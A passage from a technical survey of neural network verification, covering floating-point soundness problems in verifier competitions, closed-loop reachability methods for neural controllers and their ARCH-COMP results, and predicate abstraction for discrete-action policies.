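Sometimes proving a weaker property is enough. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, consider a robot that reads road signs. If the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4, the ranges overlap, and the verifier can't determine which sign the network will choose. But if all other scores are lower, it can prove that the network chooses one of these two safety-critical signs. Proving this can take fewer splits, although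 the problem remains NP-hard in the worst case.

A verifier that works well on current networks may not work well on the next one. The Relusplitter networks compute the same functions as ordinary networks but are harder to verify. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained to be easier to verify, yet the verifier still timed out on one image in seven for the wide one. There is no theoretical formula for predicting from a network's size whether it can be verified, so researchers usually find out by running the verifier.

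### Can the answers be trusted?

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Adding the same numbers in another order gives 1. Processors add a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines. This is why some of the counterexamples mentioned earlier violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

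This affected the 2025 results more than is apparent from the final ranking. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 sentence-classifier problems, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox received credit for 795 "verified" answers on the same problems, so at least 362 of them contradict a counterexample that also received credit. On CIFAR-100, where NNV came first, it received credit for 190 "verified" answers out of 200 and α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 of NNV's answers contradict one of those counterexamples.

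Those scores come from the stricter of two rules, under which a counterexample counted only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers replayed it. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of incorrect answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

Besides rounding, another likely reason for the contradictions is that some "verified" answers aren't mathematically proven. SobolBox tests many inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound. For some large networks, NNV uses a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox still received full marks in 2026 on two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs, because a search over so few inputs rarely misses a counterexample.

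The organisers' new rules for 2026 require the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrules any answer of "verified". If the output falls short by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't overrule other answers. Two contradictory answers can therefore both score. This appears to have happened in a benchmark on cruise control, where α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, so they gave opposite answers on at least one of the 50 problems.

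Programming errors are a separate risk. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results in 2026, and its developer attributes at least some of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers can easily catch such errors because they replay every counterexample, but they learn of a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) addresses this by training networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks don't find. Because the property is known to be false, any tool that answers "verified" is wrong. This method exposed bugs in leading verifiers. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on a version of this benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave its only incorrect result there.

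A verifier can gain points for wrong answers when a benchmark's correct answers are unknown. ACT, which came tenth in the 2026 competition, answered "verified" on all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The competition results can't show whether the extra answers are right, because the benchmark's creators had removed most of the problems with counterexamples. The extra answers account for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of a perfect score.

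Like DeepZ, PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this does not cover the software that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on 912 problems in which the network is written as a C program, with every rounding step included. The largest network among them has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet-16.

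The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs, such as those a version of Marabou produces. Such proofs would be useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the regular track without a known error, but replaying its counterexamples confirms only the 1,161 falsified properties. The main evidence for the 1,947 proofs is that no other tool produced a counterexample that overruled them.

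## Why does verification get harder when a network steers a physical system?

In a closed loop, the verifier has to enclose the state of the whole system at every control step, and any excess width carries over into the next step. If each step makes the enclosure 5% wider than necessary, after 50 steps it is more than 11 times as wide as it should be.

### One control step

Unicycle, a simple car model, is one of the field's standard benchmarks. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, describe the car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. Every 0.2 seconds, a network with 500 hidden neurons reads these four numbers and adjusts the heading and the speed. Meanwhile the car moves:

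x′ = x + 0.2·v·cos θ
y′ = y + 0.2·v·sin θ

The car starts with x between 9.5 and 9.55, y between −4.5 and −4.45, θ between 2.1 and 2.11 radians, and v between 1.5 and 1.51. The verifier has to prove that every such car gets into a small goal region around the origin within 50 steps. Each step works as follows:

1. The verifier encloses all the current states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. It bounds the controller's output over that shape, using the methods for isolated networks.
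3. It puts the states and the control values through the plant's equations.
4. It encloses the results in a new shape and goes back to step 2.

In the first step, x′ lies between about 9.345 and 9.399. The range has grown from 0.05 to 0.054 because cars with different speeds and headings really do drift apart. The new box adds error because only the fastest car with the largest heading angle reaches 9.345, but the box combines that position with every speed and heading in the new ranges. In the next step, the verifier therefore also computes the motion of cars that can't exist. A wider box also tends to make more of the network's neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds on the control and widens the next box.

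The goal region is only 0.4 wide in the y direction, so the final enclosure can be at most eight times as wide as the starting one.

The equations above step from one control time to the next, but a real car moves continuously. Many verifiers analyse only these steps, so their proofs are about a discrete model of the plant. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains that a proof about the continuous plant would also need a bound on the difference between the model and the real motion at each control time, and an enclosure of the motion between control times.

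### The wrapping effect

Suppose a plant turns every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of states centred on the origin turns but keeps its size. But a verifier that uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes must enclose the turned square in a box as wide as the square's diagonal, which is √2 times its side. At the next step, the verifier turns this larger box and encloses it in a still larger one. Because of this growth, called the wrapping effect, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the true set after ten steps.

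Turning a square by an angle φ multiplies the width of its box by |cos φ| + |sin φ|. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses an example by Ramon Moore, in which a square of width 0.1 makes a full turn. In eight steps of 45 degrees, the box grows to a width of 1.6. Smaller steps make this worse. With 360 steps of one degree, each step adds less than 2%, but by the end of the turn the box is about 480 times too wide.

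The wrapping effect can even make a stable system look unstable. If each step turns the plant's states by 45 degrees and moves them 10% closer to the origin, the true set shrinks to about a third of its width in ten steps. The box grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 per step, so it ends up 11 times as wide as it began. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule for plants of the form x′ = Ax. The real system's behaviour depends on the matrix A, while that of the boxes depends on |A|, the same matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling each other out.

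### Forgetting that the control depends on the state

The second loss needs only one dimension. Take a plant x′ = x − u with the controller u = 0.5x, so that every step halves the distance to zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, the next state is

x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5

A verifier that bounds the controller separately finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it keeps only this range, it has to allow x = 1 together with u = −0.5, although the controller would never choose that control in that state. The result is

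x′ ∈ [−1, 1] − [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]

The set of states the system can actually reach halves in width at every step, while the verifier's enclosure of that set grows by half. After ten steps, the state is within 0.001 of zero, but the enclosure extends to 58 on either side. A controller works by reacting to the state, so a verifier that doesn't track how the control input depends on the state treats a good controller like random interference.

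The verifier can avoid this without an exact description of the controller. Suppose its linear bounds guarantee only that u is within 0.1 of 0.5x. Then x′ is also within 0.1 of 0.5x, and the first enclosure is [−0.6, 0.6]. Each later step halves the enclosure's radius and adds 0.1, so the enclosure shrinks towards [−0.2, 0.2]. It stays larger than the true set, but it is enough to prove that the state stays bounded.

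### Shapes that fit better

Boxes lose the most precision. *Asymptotically minimal contractors based on the centered form* (2023) lists zonotopes and ellipsoids among the shapes that give more accurate results. A linear map turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope, so the verifier can follow the turning square for any number of steps without overestimating its size. Zonotopes also give the exact range in the one-dimensional example. If x is a noise term e between −1 and 1, the verifier can write u as 0.5e, so x − u = 0.5e.

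The description keeps growing because every nonlinear operation adds a new noise term for its own error. In networks with 200 neurons per layer, Xie and Alanwar counted about 200 new terms per layer. The verifier eventually has to merge some of them into a simpler shape, which loses some more accuracy.

Zonotopes are also convex, but a nonlinear plant can bend a set of states into a shape that is not. Cars that leave one point at the same speed with different headings end up on an arc, and a convex shape that contains the arc must also include the space between it and the straight line joining its ends. Polynomial zonotopes can represent curved sets because they allow products and powers of noise terms. For example, they can exactly describe the parabola formed by the points (e, e²), which no ordinary zonotope can. But the number of possible terms grows quickly, and a polynomial of degree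 4 has up to 15 terms with two noise terms and up to 1,820 with 12. Tools such as CORA therefore store only the terms they need. Even so, in *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's difficulties with larger systems to computational demands that grow with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

Taylor models describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. This reduces both losses because it preserves how each state depends on where it started. To build the polynomial, the verifier replaces functions such as sines and sigmoids with Taylor polynomials, which match a function at one point and usually become less accurate further away. Higher-degree polynomials take more computation and sometimes don't help.

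Xie and Alanwar show this with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose values lie between 0 and 1. For x between −4 and 4, the largest error of the Taylor polynomial around zero is 0.82 at degree 4, 2.1 at degree 8 and about 700 at degree 32. The error grows because σ becomes infinite at the complex numbers πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around zero diverges at any distance greater than π. A sharper sigmoid, such as one that switches a controller quickly between two modes, has these points closer to zero, so the Taylor polynomial works only on a smaller set.

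Xie and Alanwar replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval instead of at its centre. On the same sigmoid, the error is 0.03 at degree 4 and 0.0018 at degree 8. They used Chebyshev polynomials in polynomial zonotopes and compared the result with the Taylor version on several closed loops, changing nothing else. For two oscillating systems with large starting sets, the Taylor enclosures blew up after about 20 of the 100 steps and the result was "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved safety. On four published benchmarks with their usual starting sets, the two versions agreed to eight digits. In these tests, Chebyshev polynomials therefore helped only when the sets were wide.

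They also don't remove the wrapping effect. At degree 8 and above, both versions failed on one of the oscillating systems at about the same size of starting set, even though the true states stayed close together and eventually converged to a point. Xie and Alanwar traced the failure to the boxes their method still uses to carry errors from one step to the next.

### Bounding several steps at once

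If enclosing the states causes the error, the verifier can enclose them less often. It can treat several control steps as one function and bound the final state directly in terms of the first. In the turning example, the verifier could draw a new box every five steps, after the square has turned 225 degrees. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps the box is twice its original width instead of 32 times.

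This also keeps the dependence between state and control, because linear bounds can pass through the controller and the plant together. The verifier usually first uses boxes to find a range for each nonlinear operation, just as CROWN needs a range for every hidden neuron before it can bound that neuron with lines. If those boxes are very wide, the linear bounds will be loose too.

A calculation over k steps contains k copies of the controller and the plant, so it soon becomes slow. On a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues found that the older tool OVERTVerify took more than three hours once it had to bound three steps together. In practice, verifiers compromise by splitting the steps into blocks. For Unicycle, the group divided the 50 steps into five blocks of ten and computed a new box only after each block.

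### What splitting costs

Splitting the starting set works with any shape. In the one-dimensional example, cutting [−1, 1] into ten pieces reduces the bound after one step from 1.5 to 0.6, even if the verifier doesn't track how the control depends on the state within each piece.

Splitting helps less as the number of steps grows. If the verifier cuts the turning square into 10 × 10 smaller ones, each still becomes 32 times as wide in ten steps, and together they extend 4.1 times as far from the origin as the true set. To get within 10% of the true set, the verifier needs 310 pieces along each side, or 96,100 squares, and longer time horizons need still more. In its own tests with a turning square, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* found that the number of boxes needed for a fixed precision kept rising with time, although the true set never grew.

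The number of state variables matters even more. Cutting each of n variables into p pieces gives pⁿ cases. With ten pieces per variable, Unicycle's four variables give 10,000 cases, while a drone model's 12 variables give 10¹². A verifier that handled 10,000 cases per second would need more than three years to check all the drone's cases once.

Branch and bound can avoid many of these cases. On an oscillating system with two state variables, Xie and Alanwar found that the Taylor version needed only two pieces to prove what the Chebyshev version proved without splitting. But if every variable needs splitting, each round can multiply the number of cases by 2ⁿ, or 4,096 for the drone.

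Hamilton–Jacobi reachability places a grid over the state space instead of propagating shapes. It calculates, backwards in time, how close to failure the system can get from each grid point. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, recommend it because boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models can be too loose to prove safety. They bound a neural controller's output separately for each state, which avoids pairing a state with controls that belong to distant states. But the grid grows in the same way as splitting. With 100 points per variable, their three-variable aircraft-taxiing model would need a million points, and a six-variable model would need a trillion.

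### One representation or two?

Tools for analysing plants existed long before neural controllers, so the obvious design is to connect such a tool to a network verifier. Each part then uses methods that suit it, and the network can be fairly large. The connection is the weak point, because if the network verifier passes on only a range of control values, the plant tool can't recover how those values depend on the state. Passing on linear bounds preserves much of that dependence, but the plant tool has to be able to use them.

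The alternative is to analyse the controller and the plant in one representation. CORA does this with polynomial zonotopes. Li and colleagues instead write the closed loop as a single function g(x) = f(x, π(x)) and give it to α,β-CROWN, which treats the plant's operations like more layers of the network. In the one-dimensional example, the terms x and −0.5x then combine automatically.

OVERTVerify also uses a single representation, a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not. The program describes a ReLU controller exactly, so only the plant needs an approximation. But the solver may have to try many combinations of zeros and ones, so OVERTVerify cannot verify large networks.

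Akinwande and colleagues designed polyhedral enclosures to make these programs faster to solve. For a plant function such as v·cos θ, their tool OvertPoly places a grid over the possible speeds and headings and calculates upper and lower bounds at each grid point. It joins the bounds at neighbouring points with flat pieces to form one surface above the function and another below it. Additional integer variables select which piece applies. On Unicycle, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final enclosure was about 60% larger by volume.

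### Working from both ends

Running the forward calculation for fewer steps can also limit the growth of errors. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate forwards from the starting states and backwards from the goal or the unsafe region, and compare the two sets where they meet. For Unicycle, they use 47 forward steps and three backward ones.

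The property being proved determines whether the backward set may include too many states or too few. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, the set must include every state that might enter the region in the remaining steps. The proof succeeds if no forward enclosure intersects the unsafe region and the last one doesn't intersect the backward set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the backward set may include only states that are certain to reach it, and the last forward enclosure must fit inside that set.

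Calculating backwards through a network is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. FABRIC begins with the whole region in which the system operates, bounds the controller and the plant over it, and finds a smaller box containing every state that could lead to the target. It then refines this box without counterexamples, by recalculating the bounds over it to shrink it again, and repeats this until the gain is negligible. On the aircraft-orientation model, this refinement made the backward set about 200 times smaller by volume.

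For a Unicycle controller with 1,000 neurons, FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the car reaches the goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe states, a total of 794. Forward analysis alone, which can prove both in a single run, took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC was slower on an easy benchmark that forward analysis finished in two or three seconds. On the aircraft model, FABRIC was faster at proving that the aircraft avoids the unsafe states but slower at proving that it reaches the goal, because confirming that a set of states is certain to reach the goal takes many additional forward calculations.

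## Which neural network controllers can be verified in closed loop today?

Current tools can verify neural network controllers that read the plant's state directly and have up to about a thousand neurons, usually over at most 50 control steps and from a fairly small set of starting states. Most of the evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. It has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019.

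*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They are much smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle when no plant is involved.

### The 2026 results

Three of the tools solve the same problem. CORA encloses both the controller and the plant in polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the controller and Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but uses zonotopes for the controller. All three ran on the same server, and each team tuned its tool's settings for each benchmark. The organisers do not rank the tools.

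The table gives results for seven benchmarks. "Smaller start" means the tool proved the property only for a reduced set of starting states.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s |
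| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | smaller start, 9.5 s |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 500 | smaller start, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | unknown, 95 s | no result | smaller start, 7.5 s |

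Some benchmarks contain several problems, for a total of 23. For the full set of starting states, the three tools between them proved 14 and falsified seven, leaving only CartPole and spacecraft docking open. Falsifying a property can be easy even when the plant has many variables, because one trajectory that violates it is enough. On the 12-variable airplane model, JuliaReach started with every variable at its highest value and found a violation within seven control steps.

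The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller adjusts its action continuously, whereas in the original benchmarks the controller holds each action until the next control step. The other three tools proved that the controller of a single pendulum brings the pendulum into the safe range within half a second, but immrax found a starting state from which the continuously adjusted controller takes longer. A proof for one way of connecting the controller to the plant therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for another.

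The verdicts on these benchmarks have hardly changed in two years. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) counted only one more verified problem. In 2026 the returning tools reached the same verdicts. The main change was in speed, as JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model code and cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Only two problems are still open, so these benchmarks leave little room for further progress, and Sasaki and colleagues call for harder ones.

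### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is related to ACAS Xu, but it tells the pilot to climb or descend instead of turning. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with three inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. In the benchmark, the ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

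The pilot can respond to most advisories with several different accelerations, and the property is supposed to hold for all of them. The tools simplify this by assuming that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the worst one, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for the two slower descents. With the worst one, they proved it only for the slowest. They falsified the property in the other five cases, and each result took at most half a second. Even the worst-case proof doesn't strictly cover every choice a pilot could make, because a different acceleration now could lead to a different advisory later.

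No advisory could have prevented some of the violations. At 28.5 feet per second, the ownship would descend 57 feet in two seconds. The strongest acceleration the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, reduces this by about 21.5 feet. The aircraft are then at most 133 − 35.5 = 97.5 feet apart, which still violates the property. They do not collide at that point, because they need another 23 seconds to lose their horizontal separation. As with φ₂ for ACAS Xu, the tools' results are correct, but the property describes safety poorly.

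### Three hard cases

The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The positions and velocities start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero. The controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds and keep it there.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, dividing each of the three position coordinates into eight and one velocity into two, and took almost an hour even with the pieces run in parallel. JuliaReach succeeded only with all six ranges reduced to between −0.004 and 0.004. That set is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so covering the original would take 100⁶, or a trillion, sets of that size. JuliaReach might also succeed with larger sets, but the difference between the tools shows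 how much the result depends on the choice of shapes and on which variables the verifier splits.

CartPole is a pole balanced on a cart that moves along a rail. Its four variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The position and the angle can start up to 0.1 from zero. Between the eighth and tenth seconds, the position, the angle and the angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the verifier must analyze 500 steps, ten times as many as in any other benchmark.

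CORA proved the property after the starting set was reduced to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on a benchmark listed as "Balancing", which appears to be CartPole. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose. The narrow target probably also makes the problem harder, because even CORA's smaller set has to shrink 40-fold in position and angle.

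In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Both horizontal coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components start between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. The property must hold for 40 seconds. No tool has proved it for the whole set of starting states.

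The difficulty probably comes from bounding the controller's 512 neurons over such a wide set. Sasaki and colleagues instead blame the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, and describe the plant and controller as relatively simple. A nonlinear specification can make the final check harder, but it can't make the reachable set grow, and the CORA team reports that its reachable set "explodes over time" even though simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach also proved the same nonlinear property once the starting velocities were halved. The plant is unlikely to be the cause because it is linear, which zonotopes handle well.

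The safety margin is also thin. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is √(0.28² + 0.28²) = 0.396. A verifier that overestimates the speed there by 2% can't complete the proof. Halving the velocities lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198, which leaves far more room for error.

### Refining the plant and the controller together

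In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues introduced CLIPPER in *Closing the Loop*, applying branch and bound to the controller and plant together. CLIPPER treats the whole run as one network with a copy of the controller and the plant for every control step. Like OvertPoly, it bounds each plant function on a grid. It then replaces the many flat pieces with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. CLIPPER can optimise the slopes of these bounds, as α-CROWN does, and run on a GPU.

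Splitting tightens the bounds on the plant, as it does for a network. Suppose the plant contains a v² term, as in air drag, and v lies between 0 and 2. The tightest linear upper bound is 2v, which exceeds v² by 1 at v = 1. If CLIPPER splits the range at v = 1, it can use v for the lower half and 3v − 2 for the upper half, and neither line exceeds v² by more than 0.25 on its half.

CLIPPER can make two kinds of split:

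- **Enclosure refinement** cuts the range of one state variable at one control step. This tightens the bounds on every plant function that uses the variable, and it narrows the controller's input at that step. At the start of the run, this is ordinary input splitting, but CLIPPER can also do it at later steps.
- **A neuron split** cuts the range of one neuron's input, as in β-CROWN.

To choose a split, CLIPPER works backwards from the bound it needs to improve and calculates how strongly that bound depends on each state variable and each neuron. It then makes the split with the highest score, near the middle of the range. As with BaBSR, the score does not depend on a spurious counterexample.

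Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. They counted ten as solved, but four of those have specifications that are false in the versions they tested, and for these CLIPPER only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications and failed on the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. CORA proved five and failed on those two and attitude control.

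CLIPPER was much faster than CORA on adaptive cruise control (0.5 seconds versus 60) but slower on Unicycle (79 seconds versus 13) and on both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think it was slower on these because it encloses the states in boxes, which lose accuracy through wrapping when the car turns.

### Why CLIPPER's results are not comparable with the competition's

CLIPPER works in discrete time, but the competition's plants evolve in continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues converted the plants with the forward Euler method, which assumes that every variable keeps the same rate of change throughout each control step. The converted system differs from the original, so verifying it sometimes gives a different result.

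TORA, for example, is a cart attached to a wall by a spring, with a rotating weight that the controller uses to steady it. Apart from the weight's small influence, the real cart's swing stays the same size. Euler steps of h seconds multiply the swing by √(1 + h²) at every step. Two of the three TORA problems use ten steps of half a second, so the swing becomes about three times too large. This probably explains why both specifications are false in discrete time, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved them for the continuous plant. The single pendulum's specification is also true in the competition but false in discrete time.

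One of CLIPPER's six proofs, for the remaining TORA problem, is in doubt. The paper gives a control step of one second and requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2. With that step, a cart that starts at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65 moves to 0, then to about −1.3 and then to about −2.6. The rotating weight can change the last figure by at most 0.3, so the cart leaves the allowed range whatever the controller does. The proof may be for a shorter step, such as the 0.1 seconds used in the FABRIC experiments on the same plant.

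The other tools' results also changed with the conversion. CROWN-Reach proved seven of the eight true specifications in the competition but only one in the CLIPPER experiments, for which Akinwande and colleagues had to alter its code. CORA verified the attitude control and quadrotor benchmarks in the competition but neither in discrete time. CLIPPER's lead in these experiments therefore doesn't show that it would do better than CORA or CROWN-Reach on the original benchmarks.

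### Which parts of CLIPPER help

CLIPPER can split neurons, but it never did in these tests because a state split always scored higher. Most of the error came from the plant. In the first pass on Unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable. The experiments therefore support refining the states but provide no evidence that also refining the controller helps.

To measure the benefit of splitting at later control steps, Akinwande and colleagues compared it with splitting only the starting set. Both versions stopped at 96 pieces.

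| Benchmark | Splits at any step: time | Final volume | Splits at the start only: time | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting at later steps reduced the volume of the final enclosure by 27% for Unicycle and 40% for attitude control, but took 15% to 25% more time. If the reduction is spread evenly over Unicycle's four dimensions and attitude control's six, the enclosure is about 8% narrower in each dimension.

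A second test compared CLIPPER's way of bounding the plant with a common alternative. CLIPPER encloses a function such as v·cos θ as a whole, while other methods bound the cosine and the multiplication separately. On Unicycle, bounding them separately made the enclosure after 15 steps 3.3 times smaller by volume but took seven times as long. CLIPPER's method is therefore faster but looser, and it relies on splitting to recover some of the accuracy.

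### What makes a closed loop hard to verify?

The evidence is clearest for the size of the starting set. On each of the quadrotor, CartPole and docking benchmarks, a tool failed with a larger starting set but succeeded with a smaller one, with the same plant, controller and number of steps.

The number of neurons seems to matter less, at least for controllers this small. In the FABRIC experiments, Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers of three sizes for each of three plants. The table shows how long forward analysis took.

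| Plant | Small controller | Medium controller | Large controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 150 neurons, 2.0 s | 300 neurons, 2.2 s | 600 neurons, 3.3 s |
| Unicycle | 250 neurons, 1,303 s | 500 neurons, 1,158 s | 1,000 neurons, 2,928 s |
| Attitude control | 96 neurons, 6,980 s | 192 neurons, 5,823 s | 384 neurons, 7,223 s |

The analysis took between 1.03 and 2.2 times as long with four times as many neurons, and the medium controller was the fastest to verify for two of the plants. Each plant had only one controller of each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Training can matter far more than size. CORA took 412 seconds to verify one navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify another with the same number of neurons. These results don't show how verification would perform with a million neurons.

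The effect of the number of state variables on running time depends on the method. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports computing reachable sets for a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. That plant is linear, and the method didn't have to divide the states into a grid. *OVERT* (2021), which introduced the method behind OVERTVerify, found no sharp trend with dimension. A six-variable cruise-control problem took only 1.24 times as long as a two-variable problem, even though the cruise-control problem had more than twice as many steps. The method solves two optimisation problems per variable, so the number of optimisations grows only linearly with dimension.

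Methods that divide the state space are much more sensitive to dimension. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021), both the number of abstract states and the running time grew exponentially with the number of variables. Taylor models have a related problem, because their polynomials get longer with each added variable. But the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since CORA can verify the 12-variable quadrotor while the four-variable docking problem remains open.

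The effects of the time horizon and the control frequency are harder to separate, because together they determine the number of control steps. Neither frequent control nor a long time horizon necessarily prevents verification. The single pendulum's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, but the run has only 20 steps, and CROWN-Reach verified it in 0.6 seconds. One TORA problem covers 20 seconds, also in 20 steps, and all three tools verified it.

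*POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents another Taylor-model tool, identifies the number of state variables, the length of each control step and the total number of steps as the main limits on scale. Longer steps make it harder to track how the state changes between control actions, while more steps let more error build up. Over a fixed time horizon, reducing one of these problems worsens the other. CartPole can't show which matters more, because it combines short control steps and a long run with an unusually narrow target. To find out, researchers would have to verify the same plant at several control frequencies, and the competition includes no such test.

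## Can refinement verify policies that choose among discrete actions?

CEGAR can prove that a neural policy stays safe for unlimited time, even in planning problems with too many states to enumerate. But so far the networks have had at most 128 hidden neurons, and some proofs took almost 12 hours. These policies pick each action from a short list, such as moving a tile left, right, up or down. Such problems suit CEGAR better than controlling cars or drones because they have finitely many states, so the refinement loop must eventually end, and because the verifier doesn't have to enclose the solutions of differential equations.

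### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

- a set S of states
- a set A of actions
- P(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s

The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state s. Training looks for a policy that earns a high total reward, but a safety proof can ignore the rewards. It can also ignore the probabilities by considering every possible outcome of each action, so that it covers the worst case.

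### Policy predicate abstraction

Ordinary predicate abstraction includes every transition that the environment allows. But a policy takes only one action in each state, so many of those transitions never happen. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced policy predicate abstraction, which leaves them out. Block A has a transition to block B under action a only if

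∃s ∈ A: π(s) = a, and a can lead from s to a state in B

For example, let x and y be whole numbers from 0 to 5. The system starts with x ≥ y, and states with x < y are unsafe. The action "decrease" subtracts 1 from x and is possible whenever x ≥ y. With the single predicate x ≥ y, ordinary predicate abstraction has a transition from the safe block to the unsafe one, because "decrease" takes the state x = 1, y = 1 to x = 0, y = 1.

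Suppose a network gives "decrease" the score ReLU(x − y) and "wait" a constant score of 0.5, and the policy takes the action with the higher score. The policy then decreases x only when x is at least y + 1, so x ≥ y still holds afterwards. The transition disappears, which proves that the policy is safe, even though the environment is unsafe without the policy.

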